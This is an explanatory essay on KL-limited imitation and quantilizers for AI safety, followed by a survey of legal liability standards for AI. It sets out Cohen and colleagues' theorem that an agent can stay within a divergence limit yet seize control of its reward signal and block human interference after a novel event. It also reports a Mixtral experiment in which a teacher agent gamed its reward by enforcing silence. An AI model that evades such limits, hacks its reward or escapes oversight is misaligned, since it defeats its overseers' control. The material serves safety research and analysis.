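Suppose one program predicts that the fundraiser will always write honest letters. A second predicts honest letters until her first campaign in a foreign currency, and fraud from then on. If the extra instruction takes 10 bits, the second program starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. A million honest campaigns in her home currency don't change this ratio, because both programs predicted all of them correctly. When the first foreign-currency campaign begins, the imitator therefore gives fraud a probability of about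 1 in 1,000.

That caution is sensible in a predictor, but an agent seeking a high score can exploit it. If the agent commits fraud with certainty, its divergence from the imitator is ln(1,025), or about 6.9. After the first fraud, the second program looks correct, so the imitator assigns a high probability to further fraud, and the agent can continue with almost no additional divergence.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem generalizes this to any objective. When something happens that has never happened before, there is always a policy that comes arbitrarily close to the highest achievable value, yet diverges from the imitator by only a limited amount over the rest of the agent's life. The limit is a constant plus the lengths of three short programs. One computes the objective, one recognizes the new event, and one computes a number the policy uses to set its target value. The limit doesn't depend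 on how long the agent keeps acting or how safe the imitator's human demonstrators were.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's collection with one that behaves identically until the new event and then seeks reward. The second program is only slightly longer, so it has at least a fixed fraction of the first one's weight, and observations before the event cannot reduce that fraction.

More training data helps by leaving fewer simple events that would be new, but it helps very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. An adult has fewer simple first experiences in a month than a baby does, but still has some. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars keep finding road conditions that their very large datasets don't include.

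The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering. A very short program can compute its objective, the sum of its rewards. The agent could wait for something simple and new to happen and then take control, even if the people it was supposed to resemble never would.

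How soon a real agent would reach this point depends on the size of the constant. Cohen and colleagues call it small because it covers the code for a search, updating probabilities and a few conditional statements. But even that code is much longer than the roughly 29 bits that a total divergence of 20 allows. The theorem is more worrying for limits that developers set per token. Over a million tokens, a limit of 0.04 per token adds up to 40,000, or about 7 kilobytes, which is enough for a short program. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

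Limiting total variation distance, which measures the total probability moved, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. An agent allowed to move 5 percentage points of probability would move all of them to the highest-scoring action, so the fundraising AI would commit fraud about 5 percent of the time even if its imitator were perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any act to which the imitator gives zero probability.

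### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. Another model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

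The original model also served as the imitator. The researchers first tried the usual penalty for departing from it, but the agent either learned nothing or departed from it anyway once it found a high-reward strategy. They then built a fixed limit into the agent's network, so that its total divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, and so more reward. With a limit of 20, the agent used much of its allowance at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it then used little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a limit of 10, it used almost all of its allowance trying to enforce the silence, but couldn't do so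 as reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations, judging which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Less optimized teacher | More optimized teacher | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Limit of 10 | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model | Limit of 20 | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 | 82.3% | 85.7% |

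A total divergence of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that the model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitated them.

In longer conversations, the same total limit allowed less divergence per token. Empty responses were still about as frequent with a limit of 10, and they were more frequent with a limit of 20. The agent used divergence at the start to change its behavior, and a longer conversation gave it more time to benefit from the change.

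This supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow. It doesn't confirm that high-reward strategies are simple, because silence would be a simple pattern whatever its reward. The evidence also comes from only seven runs, three with a limit of 20 and four with a limit of 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because that agent had learned to get much less reward.

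### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of human behavior and assigns each act the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
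|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Calls to past donors | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Fraudulent appeal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The ordinary imitator averages the two models, so it has a 5 percent chance of committing fraud. The cautious imitator never commits fraud, because one plausible model gives fraud zero probability.

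If the set includes an accurate model of the fundraiser, the cautious imitator never gives an act a higher probability than she does. An agent that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator then stays within the same divergence of her. The same reasoning restores the bound for a quantilizer that has asking for help among its options. Designers can make it as likely as they want that the accurate model stays in the set forever, provided the imitator considered that model to begin with. They do this by also keeping less plausible models, which makes disagreements and requests for help more frequent.

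The imitator needs less help as it learns. Cohen and two colleagues had already proved that the cubed probability of asking for help, summed over all time steps, is finite. The probability can therefore exceed 1 percent, or any other fixed level, only a finite number of times. But someone has to be available whenever it asks, and an AI managing an emergency might not have time to wait.

The ideal version takes too much computation to build, and in 2024 nobody had a practical approximation. Developers could train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, but the models might all make the same mistake. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could prevent an AI from using abilities far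 beyond ours.

### Crimes, long plans and scale

Even an AI that imitated people perfectly would sometimes commit crimes, because people do. Cohen and colleagues' method rules out only what the demonstrators never do, so designers need demonstrators they can trust to avoid the outcome they want to prevent. The typical fundraiser fails this test because she occasionally commits fraud. The charity could learn only from people it considers honest, but with fewer examples, the AI would face more unfamiliar situations. Those people may also be honest partly because their colleagues are watching. Records of their work don't show what they would do with an AI's access to every donor's account.

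A plan can also be harmful even when each step is ordinary. Fundraisers often buy mailing lists, rent post-office boxes, open bank accounts and print letters about sick children. If the children don't exist, these steps add up to fraud. Judging each step by how often people take it would miss the fraud. It would also miss a dangerous program that an AI encoded in a million ordinary share trades. A jury can do better because it can consider the whole scheme and its purpose.

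That requires lawyers to decide whether an AI's actions can have a purpose. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. Where the law requires an intention, they propose that courts presume the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Under either approach, a court could connect the bank account to the letters.

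Scale causes trouble even if every act is harmless on its own. One fundraising call to a past donor during dinner is a small nuisance. If an AI makes the same call for every charity in the country, the donor may have to stop answering the phone. The base distribution records how often a fundraiser makes such calls, but not how many one donor can tolerate.

Hand's formula does take scale into account. Suppose a filter that catches 99 percent of fraudulent letters costs 2,000 to build and nothing to run. A typical fundraiser who runs 50 campaigns in her career would prevent about 50 in expected harm by using it, so the formula doesn't require her to build it. An AI that runs 10,000 campaigns would prevent 9,900, so the formula requires its operator to build it, even if the AI is no more likely than she is to commit fraud in any one campaign.

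### Whose conduct has to be reasonable?

Ayres and Balkin would judge the people who design and use an AI, while Abbott would judge what the AI does. He compares three accidents at a building site. In the first, a crane operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passerby. In the second, the crane tips over although the operator was careful. In the third, a computer runs the crane and makes the same mistake as the first operator. Liability in the first case depends on whether the operator was careless. In the other two, according to Abbott, current law holds the manufacturer liable for a defective product, even if the manufacturer was as careful as possible.

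Abbott thinks a computer that takes over a person's job should face the same legal test as that person. If its supplier proves that the computer is safer on average than a person, a court would ask whether the computer's act was reasonable instead of whether its design was defective. The supplier would still pay when the act was unreasonable. Abbott hopes this milder rule would encourage companies to automate where doing so prevents accidents.

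Once such computers are widely available, he would judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a driver going 40 miles an hour hits a child who has run into the road 150 feet ahead. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human driver could have reacted in time. Courts would eventually hold computers to the same standard, and could base it on the customary, average or safest technology.

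Abbott treats human conduct as a minimum that machines should exceed, whereas a quantilizer stays close to it. An automated car that brakes faster than any human driver can is what Abbott wants. A quantilizer with a base distribution of human driving would never brake that fast, because such braking has a probability of zero in that distribution. Imitating people makes more sense when designers worry about strange plans than when they want to outperform people at a task they can measure.

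Abbott's test also relies on averages. He would accept a self-driving car that hit more white cars than human drivers do, as long as it had fewer collisions overall and its collisions with white cars weren't disproportionately harmful. The second condition matters in the fundraising case, because nearly all of the AI's harm comes from a plan it almost never chooses.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) thinks human conduct is too low a standard for AI, but that many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another. He would call an algorithm negligent if it causes injuries more often than the average for people and AI systems together in the same activity. Suppose people drive 90 million miles with two accidents per million, and AI systems drive 10 million with one per million. The average is 1.9 accidents per million miles, so a system with a rate of 1.6 passes. If AI systems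 drove half the miles, the average would fall to 1.5 and that system would fail.

The standard becomes stricter as AI improves, but it still depends on typical conduct. If people and machines all neglected the same cheap precaution, as Hand thought a whole trade might, a system could neglect it too and still pass. Counting injuries also ignores how serious they are. Suppose the typical fundraiser presses reluctant donors in one campaign out of twenty. An AI that never pressed them but committed fraud once in 2,000 campaigns would do harm far less often but cause more than three times as much damage overall.

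Legal scholars also disagree about whether negligence is the right test. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) argues that courts can protect accident victims by streamlining the ordinary rules about fault, without replacing them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence for general-purpose models because negligence is flexible and accounts for the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. But the paper argues that negligence is not enough, and that regulators or neutral experts should examine the most advanced systems before they cause harm. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different applications and types of harm.

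In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme, modeled on workers' compensation, that would make companies pay for some physical injuries no matter how careful they had been. He thinks this can prevent more harm than negligence law where, among other things, consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products.

Ayres and Balkin keep the standard of reasonable care for most cases but apply it to human choices. For language models that make false accusations, they expect designers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system and keep updating it. A warning to users doesn't excuse a careless design. The designers of a quantilizer would similarly have to justify whose behavior they used as the base distribution, what they removed from it and how low they set q.

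They also hold that using an AI in place of a human generally shouldn't reduce the care people owe. A charity that replaces its fundraiser with a 0.2-quantilizer makes fraud five times as likely in each campaign. If a donor sued, the charity could truthfully reply that its AI only did things that fundraisers sometimes do, but that wouldn't excuse the fraud, because a human fundraiser would have gone to prison for it.
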